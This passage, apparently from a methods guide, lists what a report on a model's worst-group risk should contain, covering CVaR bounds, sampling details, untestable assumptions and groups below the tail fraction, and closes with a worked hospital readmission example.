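- The loss, its ceiling and the acceptable limit. The average loss belongs beside CVaR, so that a useless but uniform model doesn't look good.
- The population, the period and method of sampling, the number of examples, and whether the data played any part in training or selection. If they did, the report should give the number of candidates and the correction.
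- The sample CVaR, the upper confidence bound, the confidence level and the method behind the bound.
- Any assumption that the data cannot check, such as the value of $\Gamma$ when labels are hidden.
- Every group of interest with a share below $\alpha$. For non-negative losses, multiplying the upper bound by $\alpha$ and dividing by the group's share gives a weaker limit. A direct measurement with group labels is usually better.

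For example, a hospital that predicts readmission could report that it tested its model on a random sample of 10,000 discharges from 2026, none of which it had used to train or select the model. The average squared error was 0.04 overall and 0.10 in the worst tenth. With 95% confidence, the average squared error is at most 0.142 in every group that makes up at least a tenth of discharges. Children make up 2%, so the limit for them is 0.71, and the hospital would need to test the model on a separate sample of children to get a tighter limit.
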